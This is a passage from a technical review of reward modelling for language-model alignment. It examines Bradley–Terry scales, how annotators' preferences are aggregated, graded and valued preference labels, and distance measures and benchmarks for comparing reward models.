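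They tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both objectives. The new rule won more often than the best weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 draws. They derived the rule from a goal close to this measure of success, so the result shows that the rule achieves its goal but isn't evidence that developers should want that goal.

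The rule still trades one objective against the other, at a rate now set by the reference responses. Wang and colleagues note that lowering the reference for one objective makes it easier to satisfy and shifts optimisation towards the other. Suppose the developer in their example lowers the reference score by 3 points on the objective where the unbalanced response did poorly. The unbalanced response's probability of being good on both objectives rises to 0.93, while the balanced response's rises only to 0.90, so the preference reverses in favour of the unbalanced response. The rule also relies on choice frequencies, which can be as lopsided when responses differ in spelling as when they differ in safety.

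### Adding up people

When annotators disagree, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which can put a response with a low average utility first. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can get. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model,

P(the user picks y over y′) = σ( κ (u(y) − u(y′)) ).

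The number κ, the same for all users, determines how reliably they choose the response they value more. A training method's distortion is the average utility of the best feasible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the worst possible population, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the achievable average utility.

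If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

| κ | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 4.595 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak, opposing ones. Suppose κ = 4.595 and 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Members of the small group choose A over another response 99% of the time, and members of the large group choose it 38.7% of the time, so overall A wins half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, so every label is equally likely to favor either response, and the data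 can't be used to identify A. Yet A has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081, so a method that can only guess loses a factor of about 2.3.

Noisy choices would reveal one person's utilities if that person judged each pair many times, but average votes across people do not reveal average utilities, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. The small group's gap is ten times the large group's, but it moves the vote only 4.3 times as far from 50%. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the gap, average votes would reveal average utilities and the distortion would be 1. The curve is closest to a straight line when κ is small, so less reliable judges allow a better guarantee.

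One method achieves the bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other feasible policy beats in more than half of comparisons. If π is this policy and π* has the highest average utility, π must win at least half the time against π*. Gölz and colleagues show that π's win rate exceeds one half by at most

(κ/4) · (average utility of π) − (σ(κ) − ½) · (average utility of π*).

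This expression therefore can't be negative, and rearranging it gives a distortion of at most D(κ). The bound holds for any choice of comparison pairs and any limit on KL divergence.

The guarantees for RLHF are worse. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at most D(κ)², which is 5.5 when κ is 4.595, and for large κ it is at least about κ. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in κ. Suppose 95% of users value responses A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 5% value only B, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which beats A slightly more often than it beats B, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the policy can switch to C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents that switch, and the policy shifts probability from A, whose average utility is 0.21, to B, whose average is 0.05.

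Here the data concentrate on a response that the policy can hardly use. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address the mismatch between data and policy by analyzing RLHF with extreme rewards clipped, and they describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

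These bounds concern policies that treat all users alike. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider policies that can use information about which groups a user belongs to. If half of users value two responses at 1 and 0 and the other half value them at 0 and 1, every shared policy has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that gives each group its favourite has an average utility of 1. As with the two prompts, the order of the responses is enough to find the best policy when the policy can choose separately for each group.

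Groups can overlap and their members can disagree, so a conflict usually remains. Brodkey and colleagues' method achieves the bound D(κ) for every group on a list at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite that the policy can give them. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a shared policy from Nash learning.

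### Voting instead of adding

Distortion counts as a loss only if it makes sense to add up different people's utilities, and many economists and philosophers doubt that it does. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change their choices between lotteries, so those choices can't show whether two people's utilities have the same unit. Gölz and colleagues set a common unit by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same κ. Suppose instead that the small group in their proof values A at 0.33 but judges three times as reliably. The group's choices would stay the same, but A's average utility would fall to 0.062, below the 0.081 of the other responses.

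Methods based on votes or win rates avoid the problem by pursuing a different goal. Nash learning guarantees a policy that no feasible rival beats in more than half of comparisons, even if nobody has utilities that can be added. By that standard, any policy is as good as any other in the population where every pair ties, so the method does not fail there. Gölz and colleagues defend average utility only as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats average utility as one of several possible objectives, which also include limits on harm and resistance to strategic voting.

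Voting avoids having to compare utilities but requires choosing a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those that people either love or hate, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. They also note that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before training. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In our earlier example with groups of 60% and 40%, the Copeland rule ranks A first, while Borda count ranks B first.

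Borda count also depends on which responses are being compared. With groups of 70% and 30%, A had a Borda count of 0.70 and B had 0.65. Suppose we add a paraphrase of C, the lowest-ranked response, and everyone treats it like C. A still wins 70% of its comparisons, but B now wins 77%, because it always beats both versions of C. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer.

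Giving each person an equal vote can be defended as fair, even though it ignores how strongly people feel. Giving each prompt an equal vote is harder to defend. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but a developer who valued the improvements this way would want the first.

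## Can strength of preference be collected instead of assumed?

Developers could ask annotators how strong their preferences are instead of inferring it from choice frequencies. Annotators wouldn't necessarily have to give numbers, because judgements of better and worse can fix a cardinal scale if the things compared are rich enough. Lotteries are rich enough, and so are the whole policies that Whitfill and Slocum consider. Annotators could also judge whether A is better than B by more than B is better than C.

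*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of utility differences determines the utility function up to an affine transformation. Suppose someone values responses A, B and C at 1.2, 1 and 0. We look for a response between C and B for which the steps below and above seem equal to that person, then halve the lower step twice more in the same way. This gives steps of a half, a quarter and an eighth of the distance from C to B. The person judges the step from B to A to be smaller than the quarter and larger than the eighth, and further halvings narrow the range around the true value of a fifth.

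Such questions can also involve two different prompts. Our two developers labelled every pair of responses identically, but they would immediately disagree about whether replacing B with A matters more on the medical question or on the poem.

These questions are demanding, since an annotator may have to read four responses or imagine a gamble. Most existing methods therefore ask for something simpler, such as a grade or a sum of money, or use a signal that annotators produce anyway.

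### Graded labels

Some developers already collect grades of preference but discard much of the information. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training merged the top two grades and dropped all pairs with the other two.

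*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released a data set of grades with written rules for assigning them. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and each rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting, when both responses follow the instructions and are equally correct. "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other isn't.

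These grades distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from corrected medical advice, which choice frequencies may not do. But the top grade has no upper limit, so correcting a wrong date in a history answer can get the same grade as correcting the medical advice. Major differences in readability also get the top grade.

The grades are ordered categories, and the rules don't make "much better" three times as strong as "slightly better". Wang and colleagues still code them as 1, 2 and 3, average the three most similar labels for each pair and round the result. Two labels of "slightly better" and one of "much better" average 1.67, which rounds to "better", which no annotator chose. If the codes were 1, 5 and 6, the average would be 2.67 and the nearest grade would be "slightly better".

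Annotators also find it hard to agree on grades. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw labels scored 0.489. The score rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues set aside outlying labels and removed the 10% of pairs with widely spread grades and the 22% whose average grade rounded to zero. The remaining 7,118 pairs are cleaner, but the filtering also removed pairs on which people had conflicting preferences.

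### Using grades in the loss

Let d be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and m the code for the grade. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d). Two common modifications use the grade:

- Margin loss, from Meta's Llama 2: −log σ(d − m).
- Scaled loss, from Wang and colleagues: −m · log σ(d).

Liu and colleagues instead turn the grade into a probability z, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and use the loss −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d).

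The table shows how these losses affect the scale. It gives the best-fit gap between A and B when 73.1% of annotators prefer A, the rest prefer B, and everyone gives the same grade.

| Loss | Everyone says "slightly better" | Everyone says "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled, m = 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin, m = 1 or 3 | 1.65 | 3.54 |
| Probability labels, z = 0.75 or 1 | 0.47 | 1 |

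The margin loss and the probability labels widen the gap for stronger grades by an amount that depends on numbers the developer chooses. The scaled loss changes the gap only when a pair's labels have different grades, because otherwise it multiplies the labels on both sides by the same factor. Suppose 70 annotators find A slightly better and 30 find B much better. Ordinary training puts A ahead by 0.85. If the scaled loss gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", it counts 70 votes for A and 90 for B, and puts B ahead by 0.25. When a network can't fit every pair, the weights also make it fit the strongly graded pairs first.

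Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss penalizes correct predictions too heavily. For example, if the model scores a "much better" response only 1 point above the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.7% on RewardBench with the scaled loss and 91.5% with either the ordinary or the margin loss. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% with the scaled loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 92.7% with the ordinary loss.

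These differences are small, and they are even less certain because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each model by its RewardBench score. The results suggest that grades help a reward model learn the order, perhaps because annotators make fewer mistakes on strongly graded pairs. They don't show that the gaps became more accurate, because RewardBench tests only whether a model orders pairs correctly. When Wang and colleagues built the same three losses into DPO, the resulting policies scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way.

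### Grades as estimates of agreement

To give their numbers a definite meaning, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their theory assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the share of people who prefer the first response, even if individual labels are inaccurate.

With unlimited data, probability labels produce the same scores as either/or labels with the same average, because the expected loss depends only on the average label. The advantage of probability labels is that they are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Either/or labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, they could reach the same average by choosing 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, which lowers the variance to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove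 that finer labels of this kind reduce a model's ability to fit noise.

In experiments with simulated labels, a small Llama model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% with either/or labels to 80.2% with three levels of preference and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with both three and five levels. But a large reward model supplied all the labels, and the simulation was set up so that they were correct on average. The experiments therefore don't show whether human grades would also be correct on average.

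Even if annotators graded each preference by how many people they expected to share it, the labels would measure agreement instead of strength. Nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelt response to a misspelt one, so an annotator would give it the top grade, however slight the preference. An annotator who strongly preferred one response but expected other people to split evenly would have to mark a tie.

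### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose margins and weights by intuition. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Each boundary is a threshold ζ on the scale of score gaps, and

P(the grade is above the boundary) = σ(d − ζ).

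Suppose the boundaries above a tie, "slightly better" and "better" lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative boundaries in the other direction. If A leads B by 1, the model predicts the following grades for A:

| Much better | Better | Slightly better | Tie | Any grade of worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 26% | 24% | 20% | 18% |

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. The numbers used to code the grades no longer matter, because the formula uses only the order of the grades. The fitted thresholds show how much larger the gap in scores has to be before annotators usually say "much better" instead of "slightly better".

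This gives the grades a scale, but the spacing depends on the logistic curve, as it does in Bradley–Terry. The model also assumes that every annotator uses the same thresholds and is equally noisy on every pair. If annotators call a difference "much better" more readily in medical answers than in poems, shared thresholds will exaggerate the medical gaps.

Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if some scores and thresholds put every training pair in the right category, both can grow without limit, as Bradley–Terry scores do when labels never conflict. They prevent this by penalising large thresholds, so the strength of the penalty helps set the unit of the scores.

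They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two graded data sets and evaluated them on two benchmarks. The version with matching thresholds in both directions beat all three of the margin, scaled and probability losses in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, data set and benchmark. This result is more mixed than the consistent improvement they describe.

The better evidence comes from predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the same version predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and was within one grade 48.7% of the time. The differences between those models' reward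 scores therefore contained little usable information about strength of preference, even though the losses had used the grades.

Another of their comparisons depends on the unit. On pairs that the model misordered, the wrong response led by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But halving all of a model's scores would halve the average lead without changing how the model orders any pair, and the penalty on thresholds encourages smaller scores. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the unit.

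### Ranking the comparisons

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference without requiring annotators to state strength. It can use any signal that tends to accompany strong preferences, such as a fast response or agreement between annotators. Because some people read faster than others, it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately. The signal only has to put the preferences in the right order within each group.

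Each comparison q has a score gap s(q), the winner's score minus the loser's. Training uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the probability that q comes next is

exp(s(q)) / Σ exp(s(q′)),

where the sum covers everything not yet ranked. An extra item with a fixed gap of 0 always comes last in the observed ranking, which pushes each winner's score above the loser's. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

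Suppose an annotator chooses B over C quickly and A over B slowly. Under Bradley–Terry, scores of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices as well as scores of 3, 1 and 0, because each set has one gap of 1 and one of 2. ResponseRank also uses the speed of each choice, treating the faster one as the stronger preference. It gives the observed strength ranking a probability of 0.49 under the first set of scores and 0.22 under the second.

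Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to evaluate the gaps separately from the order. It is the correlation between true and learned gaps, ignoring their signs, for pairs of randomly drawn items. If A, B and C are equally likely and their true scores are 2, 1 and 0, learned scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 have a distance correlation of 0.86. Learned scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a distance correlation of 1 even though their order is backwards, so the measure has to be used alongside ordinary accuracy. In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank recovered the gaps better than Bradley–Terry and matched its performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

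Among the human signals of preference strength that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, agreement between annotators helped most. They trained reward models on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and tested them on RewardBench 2. Using annotator agreement to rank the comparisons raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using the strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times were not useful, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent recording reasons and other ratings.

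The signal that worked best is a choice frequency measured with four judgements, so the gain doesn't show that the reward model learned how much the preferences matter. Stated strength comes closer to measuring how much they matter, but two grades allow only a coarse ranking, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that such self-reports are noisy.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to pick the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. This is still an ordinal judgement, but each option now combines a response with an amount of money. At the stated price, the better response without the money is exactly as good to the labeller as the worse response with it.

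If every extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller, the price w equals the gap in value between the two responses, measured in dollars. A reward model can then learn the gaps directly by minimising

Σ [ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w ]².

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate prices for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising this reward always selects the best feasible policy. They also give a version that trains the policy without a reward model, called cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO):

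Σ [ β log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) − w ]².

If every price were 1/2, the CDPO loss would be the IPO loss multiplied by a constant. IPO sets the same target for every pair, while CDPO sets a higher target for improvements that labellers value more.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgements on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. For some pairs, they measured value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. They reported informally that stating a value made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer. In one pair with a high value of 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

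To check that the values contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with CDPO and another with ordinary DPO, and used each model's implicit rewards to predict the stated values of held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 56% lower for CDPO.

This comparison favours CDPO even if the two models are equally informative, because CDPO learns to predict the stated values themselves, while DPO's gaps have an arbitrary unit. Suppose each model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the stated values, which have a variance of 1. A model trained to minimise squared error keeps its predictions close to the average value and has a mean squared error of 0.91. If the DPO gaps are as widely spread as the values, their error is 1.4, so CDPO's is 35% lower. If the DPO gaps have 1.4 times that spread, CDPO's error is 57% lower.

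Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the stated values for training to match the standard deviation of Bradley–Terry gaps. But matching the spread doesn't remove the advantage, as the 35% figure shows. A fairer test would first find the multiple of the DPO gaps that best predicts the values, or just compare the two correlations.

### Choosing between two policies

Whitfill and Slocum also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of units. They constructed pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge which policy they preferred as a whole. They then used DPO and CDPO separately to choose a mixture of the two policies, based on labels for the individual prompts. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the policy that labellers preferred overall.

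CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods selected different policies in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to 60 because both methods counted as right when labellers were indifferent, so 12 of the 48 cases must have been ties. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is the study's best evidence that stated values help with trade-offs between prompts, because it tests them against preferences between policies. But the same group of labellers gave both the values and the overall preferences, and may have deliberately made the two consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes the size of the advantage less certain.

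### Full training runs

Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated preferences, using a reward model to supply the "true" rewards. CDPO was given the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO was told only which response had the higher reward. CDPO increased average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did, and its lead was largest on pairs with large gaps. It had improved more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after more than 14,000.

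Whitfill and Slocum took the "true" reward from a Skywork reward model that they had fine-tuned on their own data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists the Skywork models among those that use the Bradley–Terry loss, so the scale started out as the kind that Whitfill and Slocum criticise. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because they could have used any scale to test how well an optimiser uses gaps. But the experiment can't show whether stated values are closer to what people care about.

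They also conclude that CDPO would be worth using even if strength labels were so expensive that developers could collect only a tenth as many. That holds only if real labels are as accurate as the simulated ones, which had no noise.

For the last experiment, they trained the same language model on the values that labellers had actually stated.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
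| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is consistent with CDPO giving up small improvements in style for larger ones in substance. The importance ratings are a more convincing test than the stated values, because CDPO trained on stated values and DPO did not. However, most of the percentages are close to 50%, so neither method learned much about which response people prefer. The percentages also vary widely with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. CDPO did better on the value-weighted measure at every setting.

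On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO. Both seldom won, though, so the difference was only 2.1 percentage points, or about 10 extra wins on the benchmark's 500 prompts. If wins were independent across prompts and models, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 percentage points.

### Noise and calibration

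The labellers said what they would pay but never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum point to a survey of experiments in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would change only the unit, but exaggerating more for improvements that sound important would distort the relative strengths of preference. For example, someone who would really pay $1 for better style and $5 for a medical correction might say $1 and $50, because they won't have to pay the $50.

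Money is also worth more to some people than to others, so a wealthy labeller may offer $10 for an improvement that a poorer one values just as highly but would offer only $2 for. Whitfill and Slocum therefore suggest dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of income, but it can also remove real differences between prompts. Suppose one labeller judges medical answers and states values of $3 and $6, while another judges poems and states $1 and $2. The standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, so after division both labellers have values of 2 and 4, and the medical improvements no longer count for three times as much as the poetry ones. Giving all labellers a similar mix of prompts would reduce the problem, as would having them value some of the same pairs.

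Only one labeller valued each pair in the training data, so individual errors don't average out within a pair. On a small set that several people judged, agreement was about 67%. Squared error is also sensitive to extreme answers. If 99 similar pairs have a value of $1 and a typing error records the next as $1,000, the average rises to almost $11. ResponseRank uses only the order of comparisons, so the error would just move one comparison to the top of its ranking, but it would also ignore the size of a genuine $1,000 difference.

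It is also unclear whose values the payments reflect. The theorem is about the developer's preferences between policies, but the prices come from labellers, who will not suffer from bad medical advice. They may have to guess what a user would pay or what the developer would want.

The extra labelling time is a small problem compared with these difficulties. Grades such as "much better" and "slightly better" might provide much of the same benefit with less need for calibration. If a labeller marks one policy as much better on one prompt and the other as slightly better on two, the grades suggest that the labeller prefers the first policy overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared stated values only with labels that had no grades, so their experiments don't show how much stated values improve on grades.

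## What can be read from a reward model if only its order is trusted?

A developer might report that the average reward rose by 0.5 during training, or reject every response that scores below zero. Stevens's work on scales suggests that a statement about scores should stay true, or stay false, under every permitted change to them. If we trust only the order, we have to permit any monotone transformation. We also have to let the transformation differ between prompts, because annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt.

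### Which statements survive

| Statement | Does the order settle it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "A scores higher than B on this prompt." | Yes | Nothing |
| "The new policy outscores the old one on 80% of draws." | Yes | Nothing |
| "A leads B by more than B leads C." | No | A cardinal scale for that prompt |
| "A leads B on the medical question by more than C leads D on the poem." | No | A cardinal scale with the same unit on both prompts |
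| "This tax answer scores higher than that poem." | No | A shared scale and zero point |
| "The average score rose." | Only sometimes | A cardinal scale with one unit, and the same prompts both times |
| "The average score rose by 0.5." | No | All of that, and a unit with a known meaning |
| "Zero is neutral." | No | A response that defines zero |

The scores of the tax answer and the poem can't be compared even if we trust the Bradley–Terry scale, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. These arbitrary constants can also distort an average across prompts. If tax answers happen to score 10 points above poems, raising their share of the test prompts from 50% to 80% raises the average by 3 points, even though no response has changed.

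Even with fixed prompts, the order may not show whether the average score rose. Suppose training changes a policy from always answering B to our coin toss between A and C. The average stays at 1 if A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, but falls from 1 to 0.6 if they score 1.2, 1 and 0.

The order is sufficient when training shifts probability upwards throughout the ranking. The average score for a prompt with three responses is

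score of C + P(A or B) · (gap from B to C) + P(A) · (gap from A to B).

Suppose a reward model ranks response A above B and B above C. If P(A) rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and P(A or B) from 2/3 to 5/6, the average reward rises whatever the gaps between the scores are. Statisticians call this kind of shift in probability first-order stochastic dominance. Best-of-n sampling produces such a shift relative to the reference policy, provided that the same reward model does the selecting and the scoring and the responses don't all tie. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective also produces one, but a policy partway through training may not.

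A developer can give zero a meaning by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a polite refusal. A positive score then means that the response ranks above the refusal, which depends only on the order.

Sriraman and Block even question whether a true numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence.

### Ordering responses and ordering policies

As the coin toss shows, two reward functions can rank every response alike and still rank policies differently. Researchers who compare reward functions therefore often ask when two of them agree about policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when action a takes it from state s to state s′. They call two reward functions equivalent if

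R₂(s, a, s′) = λ R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where λ is a positive number, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ gives each state a number called its potential. The added terms are known as potential shaping. Without discounting, an agent that passes through states with potentials 0, 5 and 0 gains 5 on the first step and loses 5 on the second. Every route between the same two endpoints gets the same total adjustment, so shaping can't change which route is best.

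For a language model that gives one response and stops, the prompt is the starting state. If the end state has potential zero, shaping only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The equivalence is then the same as the one Whitfill and Slocum derived for preferences between policies, which allows one positive factor shared by all prompts and any constant added for each prompt.

Gleave and colleagues turn this equivalence into a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes shaping, which in the one-response case means subtracting each prompt's average score. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

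The table compares several learned rewards with true scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 for three equally weighted responses. The last column shows the most that a developer could lose in true average score by using the learned scores to choose between two policies, assuming the developer picks the worse policy in a tie.

| Learned scores of A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | EPIC distance | Largest possible loss |
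|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 2, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| −1.2, −1, 0 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1.20 |

By this measure, scores that swap A and B are closer to the truth than scores of 2, 1 and 0, which order every pair correctly. A and B are nearly equal in value, so swapping them is a small error, while exaggerating A's lead over B makes risky mixtures of A and C look too good. This measure suits a developer who has to choose between arbitrary policies. But if the policy can pick any response, choosing the highest-scoring one loses 0.2 in value under the swapped scores and nothing under the correctly ordered ones.

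Checking only a trained policy's favourite response can miss mistakes in how the reward model ranks the others. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A until A becomes unavailable, and then chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC distance bounds how much true reward is lost by optimising the learned reward, if the data used to compare the rewards cover what the resulting policies do. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that the bound isn't tied to the range of true reward that policies can achieve. They also point out that EPIC fails to ignore some differences that don't affect how policies compare. Suppose pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Giving a reward of 100 for the first room and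 −100 for the second doesn't change the button's average reward. Two reward functions could share these large values and disagree about everything else, yet the EPIC distance between them would be close to zero.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances also remove the effect of changes that leave an action's average reward the same. The distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they order all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, in proportion to the range of achievable reward. They tested 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and found that STARC's correlation with actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

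The method's estimates were less accurate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements. A reward that differed from the original only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the exactly opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they were useful for comparison but not as absolute distances.

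Both distances need a second reward function. For language models, the true reward function is unknown. This is also a problem for the distance correlation that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large human data set and comparing other reward models with it. A model's distance from the true reward function would then be at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true one. But a Bradley–Terry stand-in would depend on the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions about the gaps between rewards.

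### What current benchmarks score

Most benchmarks test only the order, usually through pairwise accuracy. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it equals twice the accuracy minus one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings with those from a website where people vote on which of two things ranks higher. The average τ was 0.29, which corresponds to ordering about 65% of pairs as people did.

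*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys the current benchmarks. The original RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy on chat, reasoning and safety. Long-form RewardBench tests reward models on responses that must be judged as whole documents. Personalized RewardBench tests whether a model follows an individual user's criteria when the responses are similar in overall quality.

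*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by having reward models pick the one correct response out of four. A model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time would pick it 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The best model at publication, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1%.

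One of the six domains, Ties, also tests the gaps between scores. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The correct answers should all score above the incorrect ones, and their lead should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Scores of 1.2 for "red", 1 for "green" and 0 for "brown" pass both parts of the test. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fail the second part, because the gap between red and green is as large as the gap between green and brown. Changing the zero point or unit of a prompt's scores doesn't affect the result, but other monotone transformations can.

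Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict useful results. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, much less well. Reward models well matched to the policy led to similar results even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some higher-scoring models did much worse when they came from a different base model or had been trained on different prompts.

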